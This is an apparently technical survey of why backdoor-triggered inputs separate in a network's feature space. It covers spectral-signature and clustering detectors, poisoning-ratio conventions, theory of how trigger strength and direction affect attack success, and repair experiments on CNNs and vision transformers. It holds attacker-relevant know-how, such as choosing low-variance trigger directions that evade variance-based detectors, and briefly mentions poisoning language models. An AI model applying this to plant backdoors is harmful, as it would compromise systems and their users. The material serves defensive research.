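# Mean-shift and mixture-model explanations of why triggered inputs separate in feature space

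## Backdoors, learned features and the claim to be explained

A backdoor attack tampers with a neural network's training so that the model handles ordinary inputs correctly but gives an output of the attacker's choosing whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The trigger can be a sticker on a road sign, an odd word at the end of a film review or one pixel of the wrong colour. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the attack the form that most later work uses, in which the attacker copies some training images, adds the trigger to the copies, labels them falsely, and trains the model on the originals and copies together. When the attack made handwritten-digit classifiers mistake one digit for another, their error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a classifier trained without the attack, so a user checking the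 model on clean data would see nothing wrong. On triggered digits, the classifiers failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time.

The running example comes from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018). It uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images per class. An attacker takes 500 airplane images, turns one pixel near the bottom right of each grey, labels them "bird" and adds them to the training set. Airplane is the source class and bird is the target class. The bird label now covers 5,000 clean images and 500 poisoned samples. In one of the paper's attacks on the bird class, a network trained with 500 poisoned samples classified 89.8% of triggered test images as birds (the attack success rate), compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. Its accuracy on ordinary test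 images was 92.3%, compared with 92.7% for the clean network. With only 250 poisoned samples, the success rate was 74.2%.

Gu and colleagues also allowed their attacker to run the training. In the running example, the attacker supplies only data, and the user trains the network in the ordinary way. So if the network represents the poisoned airplanes in an unusual way, ordinary training produced that representation.

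### Feature vectors and how they spread

An image classifier computes in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function to produce its activations. The final layer is a linear read-out, which computes one weighted sum per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest sum. A feature vector is the list of activations that one input produces at a late layer. Most authors use the layer just before the read-out, as *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) does, but Tran and colleagues report results from a slightly earlier point in the network because their method removed the most poisoned images there.

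Each of the 5,500 images labelled "bird" thus becomes a point in a space of many dimensions. In many backdoored networks, the 500 poisoned points lie apart from the rest. They are not usefully separated in the raw pixels. Tran and colleagues tried their detection method directly on the images and found the signal too weak, which makes sense when the trigger is one pixel in a varied set of photographs.

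The mean μ of a cloud of vectors is their average, which is the cloud's centre. Centring the data means subtracting μ from every vector. A direction is given by a vector u of length one. The dot product u·(x − μ) is the position of the point x along u, measured from the centre, and the variance along u is the average of the squared positions. A cigar-shaped cloud has a large variance along its length and small variances across it.

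The covariance matrix C holds all of these variances. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual coordinates. Each off-diagonal entry is the average product of two centred coordinates, which is positive when the two tend to rise together. The variance along any direction u is uᵀCu. For example, the four points (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have mean zero and a variance of 2.5 in each coordinate. The covariance between the coordinates is 1.5, so the variance is 4 along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 and only 1 perpendicular to it. The coordinate variances alone don't show this difference.

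That long axis is the top singular vector, the direction in which the centred data vary most. The name comes from the singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix. *Singular Value Decomposition* (2026) explains that if the centred feature vectors are the rows of a matrix, its right singular vectors are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, in order of variance. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) describes the covariance matrix as an ellipsoid whose longest axis is the top singular vector. Computing this vector requires no labels beyond the one that picks out the class. Shlens (2014) acknowledges in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* that principal component analysis assumes large variance marks interesting structure, an assumption that holds only sometimes for backdoors.

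Suppose each bird-labelled image comes from one of two populations, clean with probability 1 − ε and poisoned with probability ε. The combined population is a mixture, and the two populations are its components. Each component has its own mean, and Σ denotes the within-component covariance, the spread of points around that mean. Σ takes a subscript where the clean and poisoned covariances differ. A defender sees the images without knowing which component each came from.

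### The claim, in two halves

Write h(x) for the feature vector of an image x, and T(x) for the same image with the trigger added. The trigger displacement of that image is

δ(x) = h(T(x)) − h(x).

Feeding one airplane image to the trained network with and without the grey pixel gives one δ. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) define δ this way in *Kill it with FIRE* and allow it to vary from image to image.

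The following sections examine an explanation that makes two separate claims. The first, consistency, is that training makes the trigger add roughly the same vector to the features of every image, so δ(x) hardly depends on x. The second, recovery, is that one can then find this shift from a simple statistic of the target class without knowing which samples are poisoned. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) uses a current version of the consistency claim. It defines a "backdoor direction" as the mean feature vector of triggered images minus that of the same images when clean, scaled to length one. This is the direction of the average δ.

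Two papers from late 2018 started the two main approaches to recovery. Tran and colleagues scored each image by its distance from the class mean along the top singular vector. They called the trace that poisoned samples leave along this vector a spectral signature, and proved that it identifies those samples when the means of the clean and poisoned samples are far enough apart relative to the spread. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, split each class's activations into two clusters and checked whether one of them looked poisoned.

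Neither method has access to δ. The defender has no pairs of triggered and untriggered images, only a pile of images labelled "bird". What shows up in the pile is the mean shift Δ, the mean feature vector of the poisoned component minus that of the clean component. (Tran and colleagues subtract in the other order, which changes the sign and nothing else.) The two quantities are easy to confuse, and they differ even when consistency holds perfectly, because δ compares an airplane with itself while Δ compares triggered airplanes with birds. In the running case

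Δ = (average δ) + (mean of the 500 airplanes before triggering − mean of the clean birds).

The second bracket is the ordinary difference between airplanes and birds, as this network represents them. Chen and colleagues base much of their explanation on this difference, arguing that poisoned samples separate from the target class because the network still detects source-class features in them along with the trigger. If this difference is the larger part of Δ, a detector can succeed even if the shared vector contributes only a little.

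So recovery can succeed even when consistency fails. Suppose, as an extreme case, that training sends every triggered image to the same point in feature space, far from the birds. Then δ(x) is that point minus h(x), so it differs between airplanes with different clean features. Yet the 500 poisoned points form a tight cluster that almost any statistic would detect.

Measurements confirm that δ is not always consistent across images. Ahlers and colleagues averaged δ over 100 image pairs, subtracted the average from the features of triggered images, and ran the rest of the network. If δ were identical for every image, this would restore the clean features exactly. In a CIFAR-10 network with a *BadNets* trigger, subtracting at the second of five points along the network brought accuracy on triggered images back to 91.7%, but subtracting at the last point brought it back to only 78.6%. For the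 Blind attack, in which the attacker also controls training, the figures were 76.5% at the middle point and 4.3% at the last. Consistency therefore depends on the attack and the layer, and it is not always highest in the late layers that most detection methods use.

Some attacks are also designed to work against this separation. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, classes six of its 20 attacks as sample-specific, meaning that the added pattern changes with the image. *Lilith* (2026), a study of backdoors that respond to variants of the training trigger, treats compact and well-separated triggered features as properties an attacker may aim for, "not universal consequences of poisoning".

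Recovery can also fail on its own. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) poisoned CIFAR-10 with 500 truck images labelled "deer", using either a single pixel or a faint periodic pattern as the trigger. They then removed the images that scored highest along the top singular vector and retrained. The attack success rate fell from 94.2% to 0.4% for the pixel, but went from 97.5% to 97.6% for the periodic pattern. The periodic samples were still detectable, since their own method, which rescales the features before looking for outliers, cut that attack to 0.4% as well. This doesn't prove that every patterned truck image had moved by the same vector, but it does show that the first method failed because its statistic measured the wrong direction.

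### What "10% poisoned" means

Everything that follows depends on the size of the poisoned component, which papers measure in at least four ways, sometimes under the same symbol. Here ε always means the mixture share, which is the number of poisoned samples divided by the number of all samples with the target label. In the running example, ε = 500/5,500 = 1/11, or about 9.1%.

Hayase and colleagues also write ε, but they divide by the clean target images alone, which gives 500/5,000 = 10%. Tran and colleagues use the letter for the mixture share in their theory, for a number of images in their algorithm, and for a "percentage of added images" in their results, where 250 poisoned samples against 5,000 clean ones count as 5%. In an experiment on film reviews, Chen and colleagues take p% of the positive reviews (the source class), add a signature and relabel them negative. Elsewhere in the same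 paper, p% is a share of the target label. They describe the negative class as 10% poisoned, but their method splits it into clusters of 4,798 and 479 reviews. The smaller cluster is 10% of the larger and 9.1% of the two together.

The fourth convention divides the number of poisoned images by the size of the whole training set. Gu and colleagues draw a fraction p of all training images and add triggered copies of them, while in *Lilith* the attacker replaces images, up to a fixed fraction of the set. The difference is slight for a small attack, because 500 added images are 1% of the original 50,000 and 0.99% of the enlarged set.

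The table converts the running case, then works backward from a reported "10%" to the number of poisoned samples it implies on CIFAR-10. It assumes that all poisoned images come from outside the target class and that the 5,000 clean target images are kept.

| Convention | 500 triggered airplanes | Poisoned samples if a paper reports "10%" | Resulting ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all target-label images | 9.1% | about 556 | 10% |
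| Ratio to clean target images | 10% | 500 | 9.1% |
| Fraction of the source class | 10% | 500 | 9.1% |
| Fraction of the whole training set | 1% | 5,000 | 50% |

The two middle rows agree only because CIFAR-10's classes are all the same size. If the source class were twice the size of the target class, poisoning 10% of the source class would produce 20% as many poisoned images as there are clean target images. A ratio r of poisoned to clean target images converts to ε = r/(1 + r) for any dataset. A fraction q of the whole CIFAR-10 training set converts to ε = q/(q + 0.1).

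The last row of the table deserves the most attention. Wu and colleagues run their benchmark at poisoning ratios from 0.1% to 10%. If these are fractions of the whole training set, then on CIFAR-10 with a single target class they range from 50 poisoned images, about 1% of the target label, to 5,000, or half of the target label. Ahlers and colleagues trained their networks at a "poisoning ratio" of 10%, so on the same reading their measurements of δ come from networks far more heavily poisoned than the running case. *Mellivora Capensis* (2024), which tests a method for training clean models on poisoned data, goes up to 20% of the training set. With one target class, that would put 10,000 poisoned images beside 5,000 clean ones, so a detector built to find a poisoned minority would be applied to a class where most images are poisoned.

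## How training turns a trigger into a shared shift

In the running example, the grey pixel is the only consistent difference between the airplanes labelled "airplane" and the 500 labelled "bird". A network that doesn't use the pixel has to memorise the 500 one at a time, whereas a single feature that responds to the pixel fits them all. Tran and colleagues argue that training amplifies the trigger's signal because the trigger predicts the label by itself, and that as the signal grows, the poisoned images move away from the clean ones in the learned features.

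Tran and colleagues offer this as intuition. Their theorem assumes two groups of feature vectors that already lie far apart, and does not show that training produces such groups. Their measurements are consistent with a shared shift, which would produce an increase concentrated in one direction. Adding the triggered airplanes to the birds raised the largest singular value of the class's features from 1,194 to 1,613, and the second only from 1,116 to 1,207. With triggered cars labelled "cat", the largest rose from 1,017 to 1,884 and the second from 892 to 1,031. But adding 500 ordinary airplanes to the birds could also have raised the largest singular value, and they give no figure for that comparison. We therefore can't tell how much of the increase came from the trigger and how much from the usual difference between airplanes and birds.

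The argument also doesn't explain why the trigger would shift different images in the same direction. It predicts that the response to the trigger grows, which could happen even if each image moved in its own direction. A short calculation shows where a common direction can come from.

### One gradient step in a linear network

In a two-layer linear network with a fixed read-out vector a, the first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix W to give the features h(x) = Wx, and the second computes the score f(x) = a·h(x). The label y is +1 for the target class and −1 for the source class. Adding the trigger to any input shifts it by the same vector αv, where v has length one and α is the trigger strength. Poisoned samples make up a fraction q of the n training examples.

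Suppose the initial weights W₀ are so small that every score starts near zero. Under squared loss, which averages ½(f(x) − y)² over the training set, one step of gradient descent with step size η changes the first layer to

W₁ = W₀ + η a gᵀ, where g = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ.

The vector g is the average input after multiplying each input by its label. Image content varies from sample to sample, so much of it cancels in this average. The trigger doesn't cancel, because every poisoned sample contains the same αv and has the same label. So g = g₀ + qαv, where g₀ is the average for the same images and labels without the trigger. The update to the first layer therefore contains the rank-one matrix ηqα·avᵀ, which responds only to the part of an input that lies along v and always outputs a multiple of a.

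Now add the trigger to any input x, whether or not it was in the training set:

δ = W₁(x + αv) − W₁x = αW₀v + ηα(g₀·v)a + ηqα²a.

The shift does not depend on the input x, so every input moves by the same vector. The term αW₀v is the response of the random initial weights. The term containing g₀·v comes from any overlap between the trigger and the ordinary difference between the classes. The last term comes from the poisoned samples. It points along a, the direction the read-out measures, and raises the score by ηqα²‖a‖². The strength α is squared because a stronger trigger produces a larger weight during training and then multiplies that weight by a larger input at test time. An attacker who halves α needs four times as many poisoned samples for the same effect.

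This calculation illustrates the mechanism but is not a model of a real network. In a linear network, an additive trigger moves every input by the same vector even before training, so training determines only the size and direction of the shift. The grey pixel is also not strictly additive, because painting a pixel grey changes a bright patch of sky by a different amount than a dark wing.

### What non-linear activations change

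The first update is also nearly rank-one in more realistic networks. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (2022) proves that, in high dimensions, the first gradient step of a two-layer network with a non-linear activation function is close to a rank-one matrix. This matrix combines the read-out with the same label-weighted sum of inputs as above, scaled by a coefficient that measures the linear part of the activation. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features* (2024) writes the new weights as the old weights plus this "spike" and a remainder. Both results concern ordinary training data. Applying them to poisoned data is an extrapolation, but a natural one, because a trigger would enter the sum in the same way.

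The trigger still adds the same amount to a unit's weighted sum for every image, but the activation function turns these equal changes into unequal changes in the output, so the shift is no longer exactly consistent. A rectified linear unit, for example, outputs zero for a negative sum and passes a positive sum through unchanged. If the trigger adds 1 to the sum, the output rises by 1 for an image whose sum starts at 2, by 0.5 for one that starts at −0.5, and not at all for one that starts at −3.

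*Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (2024) finds a similar effect after one large step. The features behave like a linear function of the input plus noise unless there is a spike, in which case they become non-linear in the input's component along the spike. The effect of a given push then depends on where the input started. Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023) prove in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step* that with a constant step size, the spike carries only the linear part of the function to be learned. If the step size grows with the number of samples, further rank-one parts appear, each matching a polynomial feature. Larger steps could therefore give a network a squared response to the trigger as well as a linear one, and a squared response makes backdoors much easier to implant.

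### How strong a trigger has to be

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, solve for what a small classifier learns when training runs to completion. Their inputs come from two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance Σ. In this section, Σ is the covariance of the inputs, not the features. The attacker takes a fraction π of the source class, adds αv to each input and gives it the target label, so the training data form three clusters.

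| Cluster | Share of training data | Mean | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean source | (1 − π)/2 | μ | source |
| Clean target | 1/2 | −μ | target |
| Poisoned | π/2 | μ + αv | target |

The mixture share is ε = π/(1 + π), so π = 10% gives the 1/11 used in the running example. The mean shift in the inputs is αv + 2μ, where 2μ is the ordinary difference between the classes.

The classifier is a single "quadratic neuron", fitted by least squares:

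f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c.

It has a linear part w, an offset c, and a feature u·x whose square is weighted by β. Seddik and Seddik compare two regimes. In the linear regime, β is zero, which represents "lazy" training, where the network's internal features stay near their random starting values and only the read-out adapts. In the feature-learning regime, u points along Σ⁻¹v, the direction most sensitive to the trigger relative to the spread of the data, and training determines β. Least squares has an exact solution in both regimes.

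In the linear regime, the poisoned cluster affects the classifier only through its mean. The weights w tilt in proportion to πα, and the trigger moves a test input by α along v, so the score changes in proportion to πα², as in the one-step calculation. To keep the success rate constant as poison becomes rarer, the attacker must scale the trigger strength α as π^(−1/2), so a hundredfold cut in poisoned samples requires a trigger ten times as strong.

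The squared term changes the exponent relating trigger strength to poison fraction. Let T = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) be the length of the trigger direction in units of the data's spread (a number, unrelated to the triggering operation T(x)), and let A = αT be the size of the trigger in those units. Least squares sets β to zero on clean data and, when poison is rare, to a negative value proportional to πA² on poisoned data. A triggered input has u·x near A, so its square is near A² and the squared term contributes an amount proportional to πA⁴. Attack success now depends on πα⁴, so the required α scales as π^(−1/4), and a hundredfold cut in poisoned samples requires a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. In an example with 93% clean accuracy and α = 5, attack success passes 50% in the feature-learning model at roughly a tenth of the poison fraction required in the linear model. In both models, clean accuracy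 changes only by order π².

The squared response also makes the shift less uniform. The trigger adds exactly A to u·x for every input, but it adds A(u·x) + A²/2 to ½(u·x)², which depends on the input's original u·x. If the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes, as Seddik and Seddik assume for their scaling laws, then u·x has mean zero and variance one for clean source inputs, and the displacement has mean A²/2 and standard deviation A. At A = 4 the mean is 8 and the standard deviation is 4, while at A = 16 they are 128 and 16. So this feature shifts by nearly the same amount for all inputs only when the trigger is large relative to the noise.

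Fixing u in advance is an idealisation, which Seddik and Seddik test by training u along with the other weights, with π = 0.1. The overlap between the learned direction and the ideal one falls from 0.95 of its maximum at A = 4 to 0.64 at A = 16. They estimate that the π^(−1/4) law applies once the overlap exceeds about π^(1/4) of the maximum, or 0.56 here. The learned direction stays above that threshold, but only narrowly for the strongest trigger. A random direction would fall far below it, since its typical overlap in a space as large as CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values is about 1/55 of the maximum.

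### High-variance directions cost more

The formulas in the paper imply that a trigger must be stronger along a direction of large within-class variance. Seddik and Seddik write the opposite, on the grounds that such a trigger is already large once the data are rescaled by their spread. The formula is the part to follow. The definition T = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) contains the inverse of the covariance, so if v is one of the axes of the data cloud and the variance along it is s², then T = 1/s. The required strength is proportional to 1/T, and therefore to s. For a cloud with variance 4 along its long axis and 1 across it, a trigger along the long axis must be twice as strong as one across it.

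This affects how to read Seddik and Seddik's experiments, in which the trigger always points along the direction of greatest variance. They chose this direction to simulate a stealthy attacker, but by their formula it requires the strongest trigger. This choice doesn't affect the exponents, because T only multiplies the required strength by a constant.

The experiments use synthetic data and three pairs of image classes: 3 and 8 from MNIST (handwritten digits), pullover and coat from Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and ship and bird from CIFAR-10. For each pair of classes, Seddik and Seddik estimated the means and covariance, drew 10,000 training points from Gaussian distributions with those values, and searched for the weakest trigger that reached 60% or 90% success. The fitted exponents were close to −1/4 with feature learning and −1/2 without. Because the classifiers trained on Gaussian draws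 rather than the images themselves, the results confirm that the formulas hold at realistic sample sizes but don't test whether they hold for real images.

On MNIST with π = 1% and α = 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% of the time without it. The linear model's clean accuracy was 85%, so its 15% success rate matches its ordinary error rate, and the attack had no visible effect. The feature-learning model's clean accuracy was 97%. Under the theory, both models have the same clean accuracy, so they must have differed in some way that the theory leaves out. On CIFAR-10 with π = 1% and α = 3, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 28% without it, and the clean accuracies were 72% and 66%.

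Seddik and Seddik also trained a neural network both with frozen features and with features that could adapt. The network with adaptable features needed a smaller trigger at every poison fraction on all four datasets. This supports the ordering of the two regimes beyond a single neuron, though not the exact exponents.

They also present the π^(−1/4) law as the theoretical counterpart of a 2025 finding by Souly and colleagues that poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of documents, however large its training corpus is. The law does not imply a constant number, because success in this model still depends on the fraction of data that is poisoned. If the corpus grows a hundredfold while the trigger and the number of poisoned documents stay the same, π falls a hundredfold and so does πα⁴. Feature learning does let a modest increase in trigger strength make up for rare poison.

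### Why a stronger training trigger can backfire

A sticker on a road sign is limited in size, but an attacker who edits training images can make the trigger in them as strong as they like. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) therefore separate the trigger strength used in training, α, from the strength used at test time, which they hold fixed. They too assume two Gaussian classes and an additive trigger, and study linear classifiers with a penalty on large weights. Their theory covers the case where the number of input dimensions is comparable to the number of training samples.

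They track the trigger alignment v·θ, where θ is the learned weight vector. It measures how much the score rises for each unit of trigger. For squared loss, and a trigger direction unrelated to the class means, it has the form

v·θ = kα / (B + Cα²),

where k, B and C are positive and don't depend on α. The alignment rises at first, peaks at α = √(B/C), and then falls roughly as 1/α. A very strong trigger makes poisoned samples easy to classify with a small weight on v, and once the classifier fits them, the loss gives little reason to increase that weight. For logistic loss, the usual choice for linear classifiers, Flynn and colleagues prove that the alignment also peaks at a finite strength and eventually falls at least as fast as (log α)/α, up to a constant. A single gradient step from small weights shows only the rising part of this curve.

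When poison is rare and the penalty on weights is slight, the formula for the peak simplifies to α ≈ s/√q, where s is the standard deviation of the data along the trigger and q is again the poisoned fraction of the whole training set. At q = 5%, the peak is at about 4.5 standard deviations. The product of poison fraction and squared strength therefore also determines when a stronger training trigger stops helping. More poison raises the alignment when the trigger is weak but can lower it when the trigger is strong.

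Seddik and Seddik find that success keeps rising with α and levels off below 100%. The trigger's push on the score is its test-time strength multiplied by the alignment. They use the same α for training and testing, so the push grows as α²/(B + Cα²) and approaches a plateau. With a fixed test trigger, the push peaks and declines along with the alignment, so the linear calculations agree once this difference in testing is taken into account. In Seddik and Seddik's feature-learning model, the weight β on the squared term falls as 1/α² for strong triggers, so a fixed test trigger would eventually lose its effect there too.

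Flynn and colleagues also find that clean accuracy rises with training strength, because strongly triggered samples interfere less with the weights that separate the clean classes. This gain disappears at large α when there are far more samples than dimensions, which fits Seddik and Seddik's result, since their theory assumes unlimited data.

### The most damaging direction

For squared loss and a given trigger strength, Flynn and colleagues prove that the alignment is greatest along the eigenvector of the data covariance with the smallest eigenvalue, which is the direction in which clean inputs vary least. Because clean inputs vary so little along it, the classifier can put a large weight there without adding much noise to their scores. The result agrees with the formula T = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) and contradicts Seddik and Seddik's prose. It also means that detectors that look for the direction of greatest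 variance may miss an efficient trigger, if the features keep the geometry of the inputs.

Flynn and colleagues tested the theory on 12,000 CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and automobiles, running each experiment 25 times. They added a 2×2 trigger patch to the top-left corner of some airplane images and labelled those images "automobile". This poisoned 5% of the training set by the definition in their theory, which again makes ε = 1/11. They varied the trigger's strength from 0 to 1.5 in training and kept it at 0.5 in testing. A strength of 0.5 changes each of the patch's 12 colour values by about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

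Logistic regression followed the predicted curves closely, both on the raw pixels and on Gaussian data with matching means and covariance. Clean accuracy rose with training strength, while the alignment and the attack success rate peaked and then declined. Unlike Seddik and Seddik's fits, this check used real images.

The patterns also appeared in ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier well outside the theory's scope. The attack's success rate peaked at a finite training strength. To test the effect of direction, Flynn and colleagues used each of 20 eigenvectors of the pixel covariance, spread across the full range of variances, as a trigger at strength 0.5. The attack worked best along the low-variance directions. Both patterns therefore extend beyond linear models, although the ResNet results match the theory only in their general shape.

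### From inputs to late features

Both theories place the Gaussian mixture in the input space and then solve for the classifier. The poisoned cluster is separate from the start, and both theories assume that the trigger is a shared vector. They derive how much weight the classifier puts on that vector, depending on the share of poisoned data, the trigger strength and the variance of the data. Flynn and colleagues' classifier has no hidden layer, and Seddik and Seddik's has a single feature.

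Neither paper proves that the late features of a deep network form two components. A Gaussian cluster doesn't generally stay Gaussian as it passes through many non-linear layers, and a vector common to all inputs at the first layer may not be common to them at the last. Seddik and Seddik leave a full hidden layer and trained feature directions to future work, and Flynn and colleagues do the same for non-linear feature maps. The ResNet-18 experiments measure only accuracy and attack success, so they don't show how the late features are arranged. The same success rate could come from poisoned features that all moved by one vector, collapsed onto a single point, or scattered across the target class's side of the decision boundary.

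## How consistent the shift is in trained networks

Anyone who knows the trigger can test the consistency claim directly by computing the displacement δ for many pairs of clean and triggered images. The average, E[δ], estimates the shared vector, and the shift is consistent to the extent that this average explains each individual displacement.

Any set of displacements has an average, so the average alone does not show that the shift is consistent. If 100 displacements of equal length point in unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space, their average is about a tenth as long as each of them. Each also has a cosine of about 0.1 with the average because it contributed to it. Measuring agreement with the average on images left out of it avoids this bias.

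### Two measures of agreement

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite ways. The mean cosine between δ and E[δ] therefore measures how well the displacements agree in direction, and it ignores their lengths. The explained share,

ρ = ‖E[δ]‖² / E[‖δ‖²],

depends on both direction and length. It comes from the identity

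E[‖δ‖²] = ‖E[δ]‖² + E[‖δ − E[δ]‖²],

which splits the average squared displacement into a part that the mean accounts for and a part that remains after subtracting it. The share is 1 only if every image moves by exactly the same vector. When all displacements are equally long, ρ is the square of the mean cosine, so a mean cosine of 0.7 leaves about half of the squared displacement unexplained.

The two measures can rank networks in opposite orders, as in this made-up example with two features and four images.

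| Network | Displacements | Mean | Mean cosine | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0), (9, 0) | (3, 0) | 1 | 9/21 ≈ 0.43 |
| B | (4, 3), (4, −3), (4, 3), (4, −3) | (4, 0) | 0.8 | 16/25 = 0.64 |

Subtracting the mean shift in network A moves three images two units past their clean positions and leaves the fourth six units from its own. Erasing the first coordinate would remove A's displacements, whatever their lengths, but it would also erase the clean images' own values in that coordinate.

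Neither measure can rule out the collapse described earlier, in which every triggered image maps to the same point. Suppose that point lies 3 units from the clean mean and the variances of the clean features sum to 1. Then ρ = 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, even though the triggered features retain nothing of the original images. Subtracting the average displacement would move every triggered image to the clean mean, so they would all get the same label.

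### What an edit can show

Adding E[δ] to the features of clean images, or subtracting it from those of triggered images, tests whether that direction has a causal effect on the output. It can have one even if the displacements are inconsistent. Suppose each δ consists of a shared part of length 3, which affects the read-out, and a random perpendicular part of length 9, which doesn't. Then ρ is only 9/90 = 0.1, yet adding or subtracting the shared part can switch the prediction. Conversely, the trigger could shift every image identically along a direction that doesn't affect the output.

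Subtracting the vector from triggered features is a harder test than adding it to clean ones. Addition succeeds if the features land anywhere in the target class's region, but subtraction must return each image's features close enough to their starting point for the network to recover the original label. Accuracy on repaired images is therefore better evidence of consistency than the attack success rate on shifted clean images, and it can also reveal a collapse of the triggered features.

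### Repairing triggered images in convolutional networks

Ahlers and colleagues based their runtime repair method, FIRE, on this kind of subtraction. The BadNets and Blind figures given earlier come from their first test, which used known triggers on 21 backdoored networks, one for each of seven attacks in three settings. The settings were an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, the same architecture on GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes), and a 34-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. They subtracted the average δ at one of five points, either after the first convolution or after one of four blocks of layers.

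The table gives the resulting accuracy on triggered images, in percent, for the 18-layer CIFAR-10 networks. Without repair, it was at most 5.3%.

| Attack and trigger | Clean images | First convolution | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets: small patch | 91.8 | 91.1 | 91.7 | 91.6 | 91.3 | 78.6 |
| Blended: faint image over the whole picture | 93.6 | 93.0 | 90.2 | 78.8 | 67.6 | 50.6 |
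| FTrojan: faint pattern set in the image's frequencies | 93.6 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 75.6 | 55.1 | 38.9 |
| Blind: attacker controls training | 80.2 | 74.3 | 76.0 | 76.5 | 69.0 | 4.3 |
| Bpp: fewer colour levels | 91.0 | 0.7 | 82.7 | 85.7 | 84.3 | 66.6 |
| WaNet: slight warping | 91.2 | 13.3 | 7.3 | 89.7 | 87.4 | 60.0 |
| InputAware: new pattern for each image | 91.3 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 8.8 | 22.4 | 88.1 |

The high figures for BadNets, Blended and FTrojan after the first convolution are weak evidence for the consistency claim. A convolution is linear, so triggered inputs share a shift even before training, as in the two-layer linear network above. Subtracting the average shift at this layer is nearly the same as removing the pattern from the image. For these attacks, the consistency claim therefore depends on how much of the shared shift remains in the late layers.

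Triggers that depend on the image are more informative. Bpp rounds colours to fewer levels, and the rounding errors differ between images, so little of the change is shared after the first convolution. After the second block, however, subtracting the average shift restores accuracy to 85.7%. For WaNet, accuracy after subtraction rises from 7.3% at the first block to 89.7% at the second. The layers in these networks have turned varied pixel changes into a largely shared shift. InputAware shows the same effect only after the last block. Its attacker also trains the pattern generator together with the classifier, so the result may not carry over to ordinary training on poisoned data.

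Most detectors work near the last point, where fixed triggers have no general advantage. InputAware had the highest repaired accuracy at that point in all three settings, from 84.1% to 88.5%. Blended ranged from 25.7% to 53.8% and FTrojan from 9.7% to 59.2%. Ahlers and colleagues suggest that later layers discard image content, which a shift cannot restore. Blind's repaired accuracy of 4.3% would be consistent with a complete collapse. In a separate experiment, Ahlers and colleagues found that a Blind network classified the average of its clean features as the target class, so triggered images moved to that average would keep the attacker's label.

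At the best of the five points, repair came within one percentage point of clean accuracy in 10 of the 21 networks. Ahlers and colleagues report over half, but their table shows 10. One of the ten is Blind on GTSRB, where training had failed and unrepaired accuracy on triggered images was already 41.2%. The two worst results were also on GTSRB, where Bpp and InputAware remained 11.8 and 13.4 points below clean accuracy.

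Ahlers and colleagues describe the displacements as strongly aligned, but they base this on the repaired accuracy rather than a cosine or an explained share. They also tried setting the component along an estimated direction to its clean average. This improved repair for BadNets, Blended and FTrojan but could make it worse for WaNet and InputAware. The improvement would fit displacements that agree in direction but vary in length, as in network A.

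In the realistic version of FIRE, the defender doesn't know the trigger and has only a stream of suspicious images and some clean ones. FIRE estimates the direction from the difference between the two groups' average features and from how the suspicious images' features change under blurring and colour changes. On the 18-layer CIFAR-10 networks, average accuracy on triggered images rose from 21.8% for the first image in the stream to 72.8% for the tenth. For WaNet on GTSRB, it reached only 42.3% by the tenth image, compared with 96.1% at the best point with a known trigger. When a fifth of the stream was clean images flagged by mistake, accuracy on the tenth triggered image fell by about four points on average in the CIFAR-10 networks. Ahlers and colleagues don't report accuracy on those clean images after FIRE shifts them.

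### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch by a vector, called a token, which passes from layer to layer. An additional class token collects information from the others, and the read-out makes its prediction from that token. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) computed the mean paired difference at every layer of 12-layer transformers, once for the class token and once for all tokens together. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. They tested attacks from the table above, as well as TrojanNN, which uses a fixed trigger patch, and SSBA, which generates a faint pattern for each image.

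They added the vector to clean images and subtracted it from triggered ones. In a separate test, they removed the direction from the model's weights. With r̂ as the direction scaled to length one, they replaced each matrix W that writes into the tokens with

W_new = W − r̂r̂ᵀW,

so that its output no longer has any component along r̂. The table averages the results over the 33 models in which the attack originally succeeded at least 90% of the time. All figures are percentages, and the columns for adding and subtracting refer to edits of all tokens.

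| Dataset (models) | Attack success after adding | Accuracy on triggered images after subtracting | Attack success after removal from weights | Accuracy on triggered images after removal | Clean accuracy before and after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (12) | 96.5 | 70.6 | 0.3 | 84.6 | 95.4, 93.9 |
| CIFAR-100 (13) | 87.5 | 39.5 | 15.9 | 51.4 | 78.6, 78.0 |
| TinyImageNet (8) | 99.5 | 51.9 | 1.3 | 56.4 | 70.7, 70.4 |

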